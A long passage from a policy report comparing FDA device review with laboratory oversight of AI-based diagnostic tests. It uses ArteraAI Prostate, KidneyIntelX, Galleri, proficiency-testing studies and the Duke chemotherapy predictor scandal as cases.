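The FDA granted Artera's De Novo request 248 days after receiving it, about twice the 120 days the law allows. According to the FDA (2025) letter granting the request, the authorised test estimates a man's 10-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. It is for men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread and who are candidates for surgery, radiation or active surveillance (monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it gets worse).

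The FDA's authorisation of ArteraAI Prostate does not cover predicting who benefits from hormone therapy. Yet Medical Device Developments' *ArteraAI Prostate software secures FDA de novo authorisation* repeats the company's description of a tool that combines images with clinical data and predicts the benefit of therapy. According to the FDA's decision summary, images are the software's only input. Laboratory staff can enter clinical data, but the software just prints it on the report.

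A doctor deciding on hormone therapy therefore gets less from the authorised test than from the model that Spratt and colleagues studied. Artera may have wanted a simple first application, or it may have expected the FDA to want more proof than a single trial could provide. A reader who saw only the headline "FDA authorised" could easily assume that the agency had checked the most important claim made for the test.

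The authorised model also differs from the one Spratt and colleagues tested. They had kept the RTOG 9408 trial out of training so that they could use it as a test. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, lists 10,009 patients in the authorised model's training data, including 1,721 from RTOG 9408. That trial therefore can't serve as an independent test of the authorised model.

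### What the FDA's file on ArteraAI Prostate shows

Artera validated the authorised version on 886 men from three US sites, all diagnosed since 2005. The software calculates a raw score and sorts each man into one of three categories.

| Category | Men | Metastases within 10 years | Estimated 10-year risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 30 | 28.1% (19.4% to 37.5%) |
| Intermediate | 214 | 12 | 6.6% (3.6% to 10.8%) |
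| Low | 528 | 13 | 3.3% (1.8% to 5.6%) |

The estimated risks are higher than the raw shares (30 of 144 is 21%) because they account for the many men who had less than 10 years of follow-up. The categories clearly separate men by risk, but 25 of the 55 metastases occurred in men outside the High category. The results for deaths are much less certain because only 13 men died of prostate cancer.

The FDA compared the risk in the High and Low categories with the average for all 886 men. It did not report whether the categories add anything to the NCCN risk groups that doctors already use. DecisionDx-SCC lost its Medicare coverage over the same kind of question, so FDA authorisation might not have satisfied the contractors who rejected that test.

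The file is most useful for its details about particular groups of patients. Only 72 of the 886 men were Black. Among the 36 Black men in the Low category, the estimated risk of metastasis was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other men in that category and 6.6% for the whole Intermediate category. The difference could be due to chance, because the 9.0% estimate is based on two metastases and has a confidence interval of 1.3% to 26.3%. The FDA considered the categories validated for Black men but warned doctors to take the small number into account. "Validated" seems generous for a group that had only six metastases in total. But doctors can read the warning and the numbers behind it, which CLIA would not have required Artera to publish.

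The summary also reports a repeatability test in which three laboratories scanned 52 samples with the same model of scanner, for 15 scans per sample. It labels the two cut-offs between categories C1 and C2 without giving their values, but the results for individual samples indicate that they are near 0.31 and 0.44. Of the 46 samples that were not close to a cut-off, 45 fell in the same category every time.

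The six borderline samples did not. For one of them, two laboratories always got Intermediate and the third always got Low. The laboratories' scores differed by only about 0.01, but that was enough to change a patient's category, as in the earlier example of an invented scanner that added 0.03 to every score. The study seems to have repeated only the scanning, so cutting and staining the tissue again might have caused more variation.

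### The limits on changing ArteraAI Prostate

The authorised model is locked. The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make certain future changes without a new application if it carries out agreed tests. Artera's plan covers only adding more FDA-cleared scanners. For each new scanner, the company must repeat the kind of validation it did for the original one and meet the plan's acceptance criteria.

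The plan does not cover retraining the model on new slides. Retraining could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so Artera would normally need to file a new 510(k) before selling the retrained model. If the same model were offered as an LDT, CLIA would not require approval from outside the laboratory.

The De Novo decision created a new type of device, "software algorithm device analyzing digital images for cancer prognosis", with rules that apply to every later product of that type. Among other things, the manufacturer must:

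- describe the data it used to train, tune and test the model, which must represent the conditions the model is likely to meet in practice
- validate the model on patients whose data played no part in its development, and report results for relevant groups
- state in the labelling where the model may fail, for example on poor images or in certain groups of patients, and any limitations in the training data.

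These rules would catch some problems that CLIA leaves to the laboratory director. But they set no minimum accuracy and do not require proof that patients do better when their doctors see the score. Artera also has to register with the FDA, list the device, run a quality system and report certain injuries and malfunctions.

Artera has used the new category for a second product. The FDA received its application for ArteraAI Breast on 19 December 2025 and cleared the test through the 510(k) route on 4 May 2026. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for that test includes a similar change plan for adding scanners and file formats.

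### KidneyIntelX

KidneyIntelX is for adults who have both type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Many of these patients stay stable for years, while others lose kidney function quickly, and doctors want to know early which group a patient is in. The New York health system Mount Sinai developed the technology and licensed it to the company Renalytix.

The FDA received the application on 26 August 2020 and granted it on 29 June 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN200052*. The process took 1,037 days, though the FDA may have spent part of that time waiting for answers from the company. Fierce Biotech's *Renalytix scores long-awaited FDA de novo nod for AI-powered kidney disease test* reports that Renalytix launched the test as an LDT about a month after applying, starting at Mount Sinai, and that laboratories had run it for about 10,000 patients by the time of the decision. Medicare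 had set a price of $950 for the test years before the FDA's decision.

The authorised version is called KidneyIntelX.dkd. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for KidneyIntelX.dkd* lists its six inputs. Renalytix measures three proteins in the patient's blood (TNFR-1, TNFR-2 and KIM-1). The doctor supplies three routine results from the past year: blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove), HbA1c (which reflects average blood sugar) and the ratio of the protein albumin to creatinine in the urine.

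A random forest turns the six numbers into a risk level by combining the answers of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the training data. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. A doctor could follow one tree on paper, but following hundreds is much harder, even with only six inputs.

The model predicts whether a patient's kidney function will fall by at least 40%, and stay down, within five years. Renalytix tested it on stored samples from 657 patients.

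| Level | Patients | Patients whose kidney function fell by 40% | Estimated five-year risk (95% confidence interval) | Patients whose kidneys failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 374 | 17 (4.6%) | 5.9% (3.6% to 9.4%) | 0% |
| Moderate | 228 | 38 (16.7%) | 21.5% (15.9% to 28.6%) | 3.1% |
| High | 55 | 23 (41.8%) | 66.9% (49.3% to 83.5%) | 18.2% |

In the High group, the raw figure of 41.8% probably misses later declines, because patients were followed for about two years on average, compared with nearly four in the Low group. The five-year estimate of 66.9% allows for the shorter follow-up, but it is uncertain because the group was small.

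The levels separate patients well but are less good at finding everyone who will get worse. Of the 78 patients with a decline, 55 had been in the Low or Moderate group. The labelling warns doctors that some patients with a Low result will still get worse and some with a High result will not.

#### How errors in the inputs affect the result

Three of the six inputs come from other laboratories, whose equipment varies. Renalytix therefore reran the model 100 times for each patient in the validation study, changing the inputs slightly each time to imitate measurement errors. It counted a patient's level as unstable if the level changed in more than 5% of the runs.

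The most demanding version assumed that other substances in a sample could shift every input by up to 10%. Under that assumption, 69% of patients at the Moderate level had a stable result, and the rest could change level, usually to Low. One in five patients at the High level could drop to Moderate, but no patient moved between Low and High. Most real results should be more stable than in this worst case, but the findings show that a Moderate result can depend on which laboratory measured a patient's urine.

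CLIA's list of performance characteristics does not specifically call for this kind of study. A laboratory could show that its own protein measurements are precise without testing how errors elsewhere would change the final answer. The FDA also published the study's result, and doctors can read in the labelling that some patients will get a different level if they repeat the test.

#### Who was in the study

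All the samples came from one storage facility, which had collected them from 10 clinical sites. About 37% of the patients were Black, a much larger share than in Artera's study, while 15% were white and 43% gave their race as "other". Among patients at the High level, the estimated five-year risk was 84% for Black patients and 60% for others, but those groups had only 18 and 37 people, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. At the other two levels, the results were similar.

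Renalytix also ran the test on 104 people who had diabetes but no kidney disease. The test put 22% of them at the Moderate level and 1% at High. Using it to screen everyone with diabetes could therefore worry many patients unnecessarily. The FDA's intended use excludes screening. This limits what Renalytix may claim, but doctors can still order the test for patients outside the intended use.

#### One name for two versions

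After the decision, Renalytix planned to keep selling the LDT as KidneyIntelX alongside the authorised KidneyIntelX.dkd, according to Fierce Biotech. A doctor can tell which version the FDA reviewed only by the suffix. The published figures, the six inputs and the warnings apply to the .dkd version. Renalytix could change the LDT's inputs, their weights or the patients it is used for without asking the FDA, so the two versions could become different over time even if they were almost identical at first.

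The authorised version is also unusual for a device because only Renalytix's own laboratory may run it, and no kit or software goes to other laboratories. It looks very much like the in-house service that Judge Jordan ruled was not a device, but the FDA had authorised it as one two years before that ruling. Renalytix had asked for the review, so nobody had reason to challenge it in court.

### Galleri

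Galleri, from the California company GRAIL, looks for cancer in people who have no symptoms. All cells have chemical marks on their DNA, called methylation, that help control which genes are active. Tumour cells have abnormal patterns of these marks and shed fragments of their DNA into the blood. The laboratory sequences the DNA fragments in a blood sample, and a trained classifier checks them for a methylation pattern that many cancers share. If the classifier finds one, the test also predicts where in the body the cancer started, so that doctors know where to look first.

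GRAIL has sold Galleri as an LDT since 2021. It had sold about 420,000 tests by the end of September 2025, according to RTTNews' *GRAIL Submits FDA Premarket Approval Application For The Galleri MCED Test*. In the third quarter of 2025, it sold more than 45,000 tests for $32.8 million (Fierce Biotech's *Grail sees Q3 sales jump, eyes Q1 for FDA Galleri PMA submission*), or roughly $730 per test.

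Most of that money comes from patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA advisers to weigh cancer blood test* reports that Medicare did not cover Galleri as of August 2026, and that TRICARE, the US military's health insurance programme, had offered only limited coverage since 2025. Some hospital groups had nevertheless built screening programmes around the test. Galleri was widely used without having passed either an FDA review or the evidence assessment that usually comes with Medicare coverage.

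#### The two large studies

GRAIL's application relies on two studies. PATHFINDER 2, in the United States, contributed 25,490 participants with a year of follow-up, according to MLO's *GRAIL submits final PMA application for multi-cancer early detection test* (2026). NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial with England's National Health Service, enrolled more than 140,000 people aged 50 to 77, but the application includes only the first year of data.

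ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026) gives figures the FDA released in September from the NHS trial. About 66% of people with a positive result had cancer. Over a year, the test found about 30% of the cancers that doctors eventually diagnosed.

Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 100 of them have a cancer that doctors will diagnose within a year. At these rates, Galleri would flag 30 of the 100, miss the other 70 and wrongly flag about 15 people without cancer. The invented screening test described earlier found most cancers but raised far more false alarms. A positive Galleri result should be taken seriously, but a negative one is weak reassurance, and doctors worry that people who get one will skip mammograms or colonoscopies.

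The American figures are slightly less favourable. In a new analysis of the US study, 287 people had a positive result, and doctors eventually diagnosed cancer in 173 of them. The other 114, or 40%, had false alarms, which can lead to expensive scans and further tests without a clear answer. Galleri was better at finding less common cancers, such as those of the liver and ovary, than common ones like prostate cancer.

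GRAIL says the test found four to seven times more cancers than standard care alone, and that most were at earlier stages (Disabled World's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), which reprints the company's announcement). Finding more cancers is only worthwhile if it changes what happens to patients. The NHS trial was supposed to provide some evidence of this, and its main goal was to show that screening reduces the number of late-stage diagnoses. In February 2026, shortly after filing its application, GRAIL reported that the trial had missed this goal.

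The failure leaves Galleri's clinical utility unproven, even though the trial had 140,000 people and GRAIL itself had chosen late-stage cancers as the outcome. It does not prove that Galleri is useless, because the trial was not designed to measure deaths and might have missed a reduction in late-stage cancers that was too small or too slow to detect. The trial data in GRAIL's application stop after the first year, so they do not include this result, and ABC News found no mention of it in the FDA's review.

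#### A new version of the test

The FDA regards the current Galleri as a completely different product from the one in the two studies, according to ABC News. GRAIL could not repeat studies of that size each time it improved the test, so it ran the new version on frozen blood samples it had kept from the participants and compared the results. pharmaphorum's *Grail plans FDA filing for cancer blood test after new trial* calls these comparisons bridging analyses.

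This is a sensible solution, as long as freezing affects the samples of people with and without cancer in the same way. Under CLIA, GRAIL's laboratory could validate the new version and start using it, but the FDA required the company to show that the results of two large studies still applied to that version. Anyone reading a published study of Galleri also needs to know which version the researchers used.

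#### The panel's vote and the FDA's decision

Galleri is going through premarket approval, the most demanding route. On 23 September 2026 a panel of outside experts discussed the application in public and voted on three questions:

- Is the test safe? All ten members voted yes.
- Is it effective? Six voted yes and four voted no.
- Do its benefits outweigh its risks? Seven voted yes, two voted no and one abstained.

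The close vote on effectiveness is probably the most informative. FDA staff had raised no major safety concerns, but they asked the panel to discuss whether Galleri finds enough early-stage cancers for GRAIL to sell it as "early detection". GRAIL had already been selling the test to patients for five years.

The FDA usually follows its panels' advice but does not have to. GRAIL's chief executive, Josh Ofman, told investors in August that he expected approval in the first part of 2027, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA had announced no decision by early December 2026. Until it decides, the rules for changing the model and the wording of the intended use are not final, and the public record consists mostly of the panel documents and the studies. If the FDA approves Galleri, GRAIL will generally need the agency's permission for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

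### Why the companies went to the FDA

None of the three companies needed FDA authorisation to start selling, so each must have had another reason to seek it. Renalytix hoped that authorisation would increase use of its test, influence clinical guidelines, expand insurance coverage and help it get approvals abroad, according to Renal Interventions' *Renalytix granted FDA De Novo authorisation for CKD test*. Insurance coverage matters even more to GRAIL, because most people will not pay $700 out of pocket every year for a screening test.

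Artera sought authorisation for a different reason. It said that authorisation lets qualified pathology laboratories around the country use its software at the point of diagnosis. A hospital can now scan its own slides and upload them, and Artera's servers return a report for the hospital's pathologist to approve. Without authorisation, this arrangement would have raised the same question that the FDA asked about OvaCheck, which was whether the company was supplying a device.

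The companies seem to have applied to the FDA mainly for the commercial benefits and less out of fear of its 2024 rule. Renalytix applied long before the rule existed, and GRAIL completed its application ten months after a court cancelled it. Artera applied while the rule was in force, but the rule would have exempted most tests already on sale from premarket review.

These benefits are much smaller for many other laboratories. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients has no plans to distribute it and may be unable to afford a submission, which the FDA estimated could cost millions of dollars. A company with weak results has a reason to avoid FDA review. Tests that are never submitted to the FDA could therefore be worse on average than these three, though some may be just as good but serve too few patients to justify the expense.

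The FDA's records can't settle this, partly because they leave out most failures. The agency publishes decision summaries for De Novo requests it grants, but does not normally publish requests that it declines or that companies withdraw. ArteraAI Prostate and KidneyIntelX.dkd appear in the records because the FDA granted their requests. In many cases, a laboratory whose request failed could keep selling the same test as an LDT without telling customers that it had applied.

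## What is known about errors and harm from unreviewed tests

Most LDTs have no public file like the FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate, so researchers have had to look for errors in other ways. The best numbers come from exercises in which many laboratories test the same samples, but these mostly involve gene variants with a known right answer, so they are a poor guide to AI risk scores. The most instructive failure of a trained model happened in clinical trials at Duke University.

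### Tests for known gene variants

Some cancer drugs work only if the tumour has, or lacks, a particular variant (a change in a gene's DNA sequence). Kim, Bartley and colleagues, in *Comparison of laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved assays* (2018), looked at how well laboratories found variants in three such genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS. Some laboratories used LDTs and others used FDA-approved companion diagnostics. The data came from the proficiency programme of the College of American Pathologists (CAP). Across 6,897 answers on 35 samples, both kinds of test were right more than 97% of the time. The two kinds differed in accuracy on a few rare variants, but neither was consistently better.

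The study is good evidence that laboratories can build accurate tests for these genes. It is weaker evidence about FDA review, because more than 60% of the laboratories with an approved test had adapted it, for example to accept other types of sample or run on other instruments. An adapted test counts as an LDT, so the study largely compared tests that laboratories had built with approved tests they had altered.

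Merker, Devereaux and colleagues (2019), in *Proficiency testing of standardized samples shows very high interlaboratory agreement*, analysed results from 111 laboratories that used next-generation sequencing, which reads many genes at once. Overall accuracy was 98.3%, and the few missed variants had no clear link to the laboratory's equipment or method. The exercise was fairly easy, though, because it covered ten variants, each a single-letter DNA change present in at least 15% of the copies of the gene in the sample. In a biopsy that contains a lot of healthy tissue, a variant can be present in a much smaller share of the copies.

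A harder exercise gave worse results. In 2016, a working group called SPOT/Dx launched a pilot because it wanted doctors to be able to choose the right drug whichever test a patient had, according to Tapestry Networks' *Implications of performance variation in next-generation sequencing-based laboratory-developed tests for oncology* (2024). The pilot's "wet" samples were cells that the organisers had genetically engineered, so they tested every step from handling tissue to reporting a result. Its "dry" samples were sequence files with variants inserted by computer, which tested only the laboratory's software.

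The samples contained 36 variants of KRAS and NRAS, at 5% or 15% of gene copies. Doctors test these genes to decide whether to give the drug panitumumab to a patient with advanced colorectal cancer. The drug does not help if the tumour has one of the variants, so a laboratory that misses a variant may expose a patient to side effects for no benefit.

Pfeifer and colleagues' *Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance* (2022) reports that, of the 19 laboratories that tested both kinds of sample, seven got every variant right, three made fewer than five errors, and nine made five or more. Most errors were missed variants.

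Part of the difference between these results and 98% accuracy arises because small error rates compound across many variants. A laboratory with a 97% chance of finding each of 36 variants would find all of them only about 33% of the time (0.97³⁶), close to the 37% in the pilot. But if errors were random, fewer than 1% of such laboratories would make five or more. Nearly half did, so some laboratories must have had specific weaknesses.

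In *SPOT/Dx Pilot Reanalysis and College of American Pathologists Proficiency Testing* (2024), CAP members Zehir, Nardi and colleagues adjusted the pilot data for differences in method and compared them with CAP's own programme.

| Share of KRAS and NRAS variants detected | Changes to one DNA letter | Changes to several letters |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT/Dx pilot, reanalysed | 96.8% (716 of 740) | 81.1% (129 of 159) |
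| CAP programme, 2019 to 2022 | 97.2% (2,671 of 2,748) | 91.8% (1,853 of 2,019) |

Some of the multi-letter variants in the pilot are very rare, and others have never been seen in a patient. Zehir and colleagues conclude that the pilot does not generalise to all molecular cancer testing and should not guide policy on it. CAP has an interest, since it runs the competing programme and accredits many of the laboratories, but the objection is reasonable because an error on a variant that no patient has does no harm.

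Still, the reanalysis suggests that laboratories do best on the variants they expect. Practice may also help. By 2022, laboratories in CAP's programme were detecting five multi-letter variants in these two genes 97.3% of the time.

Other comparisons are less favourable to LDTs. *The Significance of External Quality Assessment Schemes for Molecular Testing* (2022), a review of programmes like CAP's, cites several studies in which success rates differed significantly between laboratories using LDTs and those using approved companion diagnostics. In one 2020 study, older in-house methods were worse than commercial kits at finding an EGFR variant that matters in lung cancer.

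The favourable studies remain central to the laboratories' case. In a September 2026 letter to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which had sued the FDA over its rule, cited Kim and Merker as evidence of "excellent performance".

### The FDA's 20 cases

The FDA has mostly argued from individual failures. In November 2015 it published *The Public Health Evidence for FDA Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests*, a report on 20 tests that it believed had harmed or may have harmed patients. The report included OvaCheck and OvaSure, the ovarian cancer tests described earlier.

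Within a month, laboratories responded to the report with the Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015), which reviews each case and concludes that FDA oversight might have prevented harm from only a few of the tests.

Some of its objections are persuasive. In one case, a vitamin D test gave wrong results because some of a company's laboratories had not followed procedures and some calibration materials may have been faulty. CLIA already covers such mistakes, and they can happen with an FDA-cleared test too. In another case, clinics used a supposed autism test to justify treatments far outside accepted medicine. FDA review of the test might not have stopped doctors willing to do that.

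The society accepted that there were problems with several other tests, including a fibromyalgia test, a genetic test said to predict heart disease and the response to statins, and OvaSure, which it agreed lacked validity. It argued that a modernised CLIA would have dealt with these problems. But the existing CLIA had let laboratories sell the tests. Almost eleven years later, in its 2026 letter, the society was still asking CMS to require laboratories to establish clinical validity.

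Neither document can show how common bad tests are. The FDA chose its 20 cases because something had gone wrong, and the society points out that laboratories offer thousands of other tests. The cases do show that tests with little evidence behind them can reach patients and sometimes cause serious harm. In a later discussion paper, the FDA wrote that women without symptoms were offered ovarian screening tests and had unnecessary major surgery before the tests were shown to be ineffective.

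### Early COVID-19 tests

The FDA rarely sees the validation files for a large group of LDTs, but it did in 2020. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories start using their own COVID-19 tests once they had validated them, provided they applied for emergency authorisation within 15 business days. The FDA analysed 125 applications from laboratories and found problems with the design or validation of the test in 82 of them (66%), according to *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020), a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel.

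A validation problem can be a gap in the evidence for a test that works well, so fewer than 66% of the tests may have given unreliable results. The FDA denied several applications, but in most cases it helped the laboratory correct the problem and let testing continue. Laboratories were also working in a hurry, and the FDA at first accepted validation on artificial samples because so few patient samples were available.

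The 66% figure also does not show that LDTs are worse than kits, because Shuren and Stenzel report "similar problems" among commercial manufacturers, though they give no number for comparison. They argue for one legal framework for all tests, and their findings fit that argument better than the idea that laboratories are unusually careless. Outside reviewers found fixable mistakes in both groups, and for laboratories they did so using applications of about 40 pages, compared with about 1,000 for full approval.

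### The chemotherapy predictors at Duke

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University reported in *Nature Medicine* that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work against a patient's tumour. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant cells from a standard collection of laboratory-grown cancer cells. They measured the activity of thousands of genes in both groups, found the genes whose activity differed most, and trained a model to combine those measurements into a score. A tumour whose gene activity resembled that of the sensitive cells was supposed to respond to the drug.

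The idea was attractive because doctors often have to choose between several drugs with little evidence about which will work. Starting in 2007, Duke opened three trials, two in lung cancer and one in breast cancer, in which the models helped decide which drug a patient received. More than 100 patients enrolled.

Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, who had earlier found flaws in the OvaCheck research, worked at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Colleagues there wanted to use the Duke method, so the two statisticians tried to reproduce it from the public data. The published description was too vague to follow. They had to work backwards from the results to guess what the Duke team must have done, an approach they called "forensic bioinformatics". Their 2009 paper in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* describes several errors:

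- Some published gene lists were off by one row, so they named the neighbours of the genes the software had picked.
- For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" seemed to be swapped.
- Some samples used to test a model appeared more than once, and a few were labelled sensitive in one place and resistant in another.
- Some genes in the lists could not have come from the analysis, because the chips that measured gene activity did not cover them.

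The off-by-one error might have been a clerical mistake in the published lists that did not affect the predictions. Swapped labels are much more dangerous. A model trained on them separates the two groups of cells just as cleanly and still produces confident scores, but it steers patients towards the drug less likely to work, and a doctor who saw only the score would have no way to notice.

Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked outside experts to review the method. Duke did not give the reviewers a new critique Baggerly had sent, which described further errors in data the Duke team had just posted. The reviewers supported the method, and the trials resumed in early 2010. That July, *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar, and more than 30 statisticians and other scientists asked the National Cancer Institute to have the trials stopped.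 Duke suspended them again and closed them permanently later that year. Journals retracted the main papers, and in 2015 the federal Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had falsified research data.

#### Whether FDA review would have helped

The Duke models were among the FDA's 20 cases. The Association for Molecular Pathology objects that no laboratory sold them for ordinary care and that the problem was caused by misconduct, which a review of the test would not have uncovered. It also notes that the FDA looked at one of the trials in 2009 and concluded that Duke should have filed an application for it. A 2011 audit also found that Duke had not applied for permission to study an investigational device. The FDA therefore already had some authority over these trials but acted late.

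The society is right that the case is not an example of a commercial LDT going wrong, but its claim that the test "did not cause patient harm" is too confident. Because the trials used established drugs, it is hard to prove that any particular patient did worse, but that doesn't show that nobody did.

Misconduct is also only part of the explanation. Reviewers can reject a model without proving fraud. They could ask the developers to lock it and apply it to new samples whose outcomes the developers had not seen. Swapped labels would probably have led to poor predictions, although a developer willing to fabricate the new results too might still have succeeded.

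#### The 2012 recommendations

At the request of the National Cancer Institute, the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, investigated what had gone wrong. Its 2012 report, *Evolution of Translational Omics*, recommends a sequence of steps for tests that combine many molecular measurements through a computer model:

1. Developers should confirm the model on samples that played no part in building it, preferably from another institution. They should release the data, the code and an exact description of the method.
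2. They should lock the whole procedure, including the computer model, and validate it in a CLIA-certified laboratory on samples whose outcomes the staff do not know.
3. Only then should a trial use the test to choose treatment. The developers should consult the FDA first, and should not change the test during the trial.

The Institute also wanted universities, journals and funders to take more responsibility for checking such work. It advised the FDA to finalise its policy on LDTs, which the agency did not do until 2024.

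These steps would have caught most of the errors at Duke, but they are only recommendations. CLIA does not require a laboratory to release its data or code or to confirm a model at another institution. Baggerly and Coombes could find the errors only because much of the data was public. If a company had built the same models from private data and sold only the scores, the two statisticians could not have reconstructed the analysis.

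### Why agreement on a variant says little about a risk score

A proficiency study uses samples for which the correct results are already known. The SPOT/Dx organisers put the variants into the cells themselves. In the study by Merker and colleagues, a separate method called digital PCR measured how much of each variant was present, so the researchers could check the amounts the laboratories reported as well as whether they correctly identified each variant as present or absent.

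A patient's ten-year risk estimate can't be checked on the day of the test, and it may not be possible to check even after ten years. Suppose 100 men take two prostate cancer tests. The first gives every man a 10% risk that his cancer will spread within ten years. The second gives 50 of them a 2% risk and the other 50 an 18% risk. Ten years later, the cancer has spread in one man from the low-risk half and nine from the high-risk half. Both tests were right on average, since each predicted ten cases. The second test was far more useful, but no individual result from either test can be proved right or wrong.

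Outcomes can reveal a bad model only in large groups, and only slowly. Suppose a laboratory tells 200 men that their ten-year risk is 5% when it is really 10%. If cases appear at a steady rate, there will be about four after two years instead of the predicted two. Four or more cases would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the score were right, so this would be weak evidence of an error. After ten years there would be about 20 cases instead of 10, which would be very unlikely to be chance. By then the men would have made their treatment decisions long ago, and the laboratory might have replaced the model several times.

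Comparing laboratories does not solve this, since a private model may run in only one. Ten laboratories that licensed the same model would probably agree closely, but they would also share its mistakes. Two companies' models might disagree because one of them is wrong or because they predict different things, such as death and the spread of cancer. An exercise like SPOT/Dx could send the same slides to several laboratories, as Artera did with three, but this would test only precision, meaning whether a score is repeatable.

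The 97% and 98% figures therefore apply to laboratories that look for known variants, and there is no good reason to expect AI scores to match them. The COVID-19 figure of 66% does not apply to AI scores either, because a virus is either in the sample or not, and those laboratories were working in an emergency.

The evidence on trained models is mostly a few cases. The OvaCheck research and the Duke models failed when outsiders examined the data, and neither was ever sold for routine care in the United States. LabCorp did sell OvaSure for a few months. KidneyIntelX and ArteraAI Prostate did reasonably well in the studies that the FDA examined. Both good and bad models therefore exist, but these tests are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate which kind is more common.

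### Why the rate of harm is unknown

Researchers cannot calculate how often LDTs harm patients. There is no count of the tests laboratories run or of the patients hurt by wrong results, because the FDA has generally not required laboratories to list their LDTs or report injuries from them.

The dispute over a Lyme disease test shows how easily people can misread what little data there is. The FDA's 2015 report mentioned eight false positives, and laboratories had run the test 50,000 to 70,000 times. The Association for Molecular Pathology divided eight by the lower total and concluded that only 0.016% of the tests were false positives. But those eight were only the ones that somebody noticed and reported, so they would not include a patient who had a false positive, took antibiotics and felt better.

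The FDA's estimate of the harm its 2024 rule would prevent is not much firmer. The top of its range for the rule's yearly benefits was about 11 times the bottom. The estimate depended on several uncertain inputs, including the share of diagnostic errors that come from laboratory analysis, the share of tests that are LDTs and the share of LDTs that are "problematic". Commenters criticised the FDA's assumptions, and some argued that LDTs perform better than authorised tests. Errors in inputs like these multiply, so if three of them could each be too high or too low by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of eight in either direction.

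Mandatory injury reports would help reveal some faults, such as a bad batch of chemicals that suddenly produces strange results, but they would help less with errors in a risk score. Cancer spreads in a few low-risk men even when the score is accurate, so a doctor whose low-risk patient developed metastases would have no particular reason to think the test had failed. The doctor would probably not report the case, even if the model was giving low scores to hundreds of men who should have had high ones.

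False negative results from screening are also easy to miss. Researchers in the NHS-Galleri trial could count the cancers the test missed because they followed every participant. In ordinary care, if another hospital finds a cancer a year after a negative result, the laboratory that ran the test may never hear about it.

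## What product rules reveal about a model that service rules do not

Nobody knows how often LDTs harm patients, partly because laboratories keep most of the relevant facts in their own files. A doctor looking into a wrong score would want to know which patients the test was meant for, which version of the model produced the score, and whether other patients had the same problem. If the FDA has authorised the test as a device, some of these facts are public and the manufacturer must report others to the agency.

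### Device and laboratory rules compared

New York's entries in this table apply only to tests that the state reviews.

| | FDA-authorised device | LDT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed intended use | The FDA authorises the test for stated patients and purposes | New York approves the intended use. Payers limit only which patients they will pay for. |
| Public summary of the evidence | The FDA publishes one for many devices | Usually nobody, unless a Medicare contractor writes a coverage policy that discusses the studies |
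| Named version | The FDA's records identify the version it authorised | Nobody publicly. New York requires a locked algorithm. |
| Approval of changes | The FDA, for significant changes | New York, for most changes to the procedure. Under CLIA, the laboratory's own director. |
| Injury reports | The manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA | Nobody requires them in general. CLIA requires the laboratory to record complaints. |
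| Recall | The manufacturer corrects or withdraws the device, and the FDA can order this in dangerous cases | Nobody can recall the model. CLIA requires corrected reports, and CMS can suspend a laboratory that breaks its rules. |
| Accountable manufacturer | A company registered with the FDA | Under CLIA, the laboratory's owner and director, but not an outside company that supplied the model |

Arnold & Porter describes oversight of LDTs as fragmented and advises companies to work out which authority covers each component of a test. A company can pay lawyers to do this, but it isn't obvious where a doctor who suspects one report is wrong should start.

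Public records allow researchers to count recalls of AI devices. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been involved in 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, which suggests that FDA review missed some faults that users soon found. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI-based LDTs, so nobody can tell from the 6% whether devices are safer than LDTs, but hospitals can at least find out which devices had problems.

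### When the laboratory changes the model

Suppose 1,000 men take the prostate test described earlier. Of these, 300 score above the threshold of 0.5 and another 120 score between 0.4 and 0.5. If the laboratory lowers the threshold to 0.4, the share of men classified as high risk rises from 30% to 42%. A man with a score of 0.45 would move from low risk to high risk even though neither his score nor his cancer had changed.

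CLIA requires the laboratory to tell its clients about a change like this, so the man's doctor should hear of it. CMS and outside researchers probably would not learn of it, because the billing code would stay the same.

A device manufacturer would normally need the FDA's permission for such a change, but it can get permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan, as Artera did for new scanners. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts:

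1. A description of the specific changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. An earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, gives more detail on what users and the public should learn. Under that version, the company should tell users that the device has a plan, and update the labelling with the updated device's performance and supporting data. The public summary should describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the results an updated device must achieve before release, although the company can withhold trade secrets.

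Under the same guidance, a company that departs from its plan would generally make its device "adulterated and misbranded", so selling it would be illegal. The FDA could go to court to stop sales or seize the device. A laboratory director who ignored a similar plan for an LDT would break the laboratory's own procedures, and an inspector might notice at the next visit.

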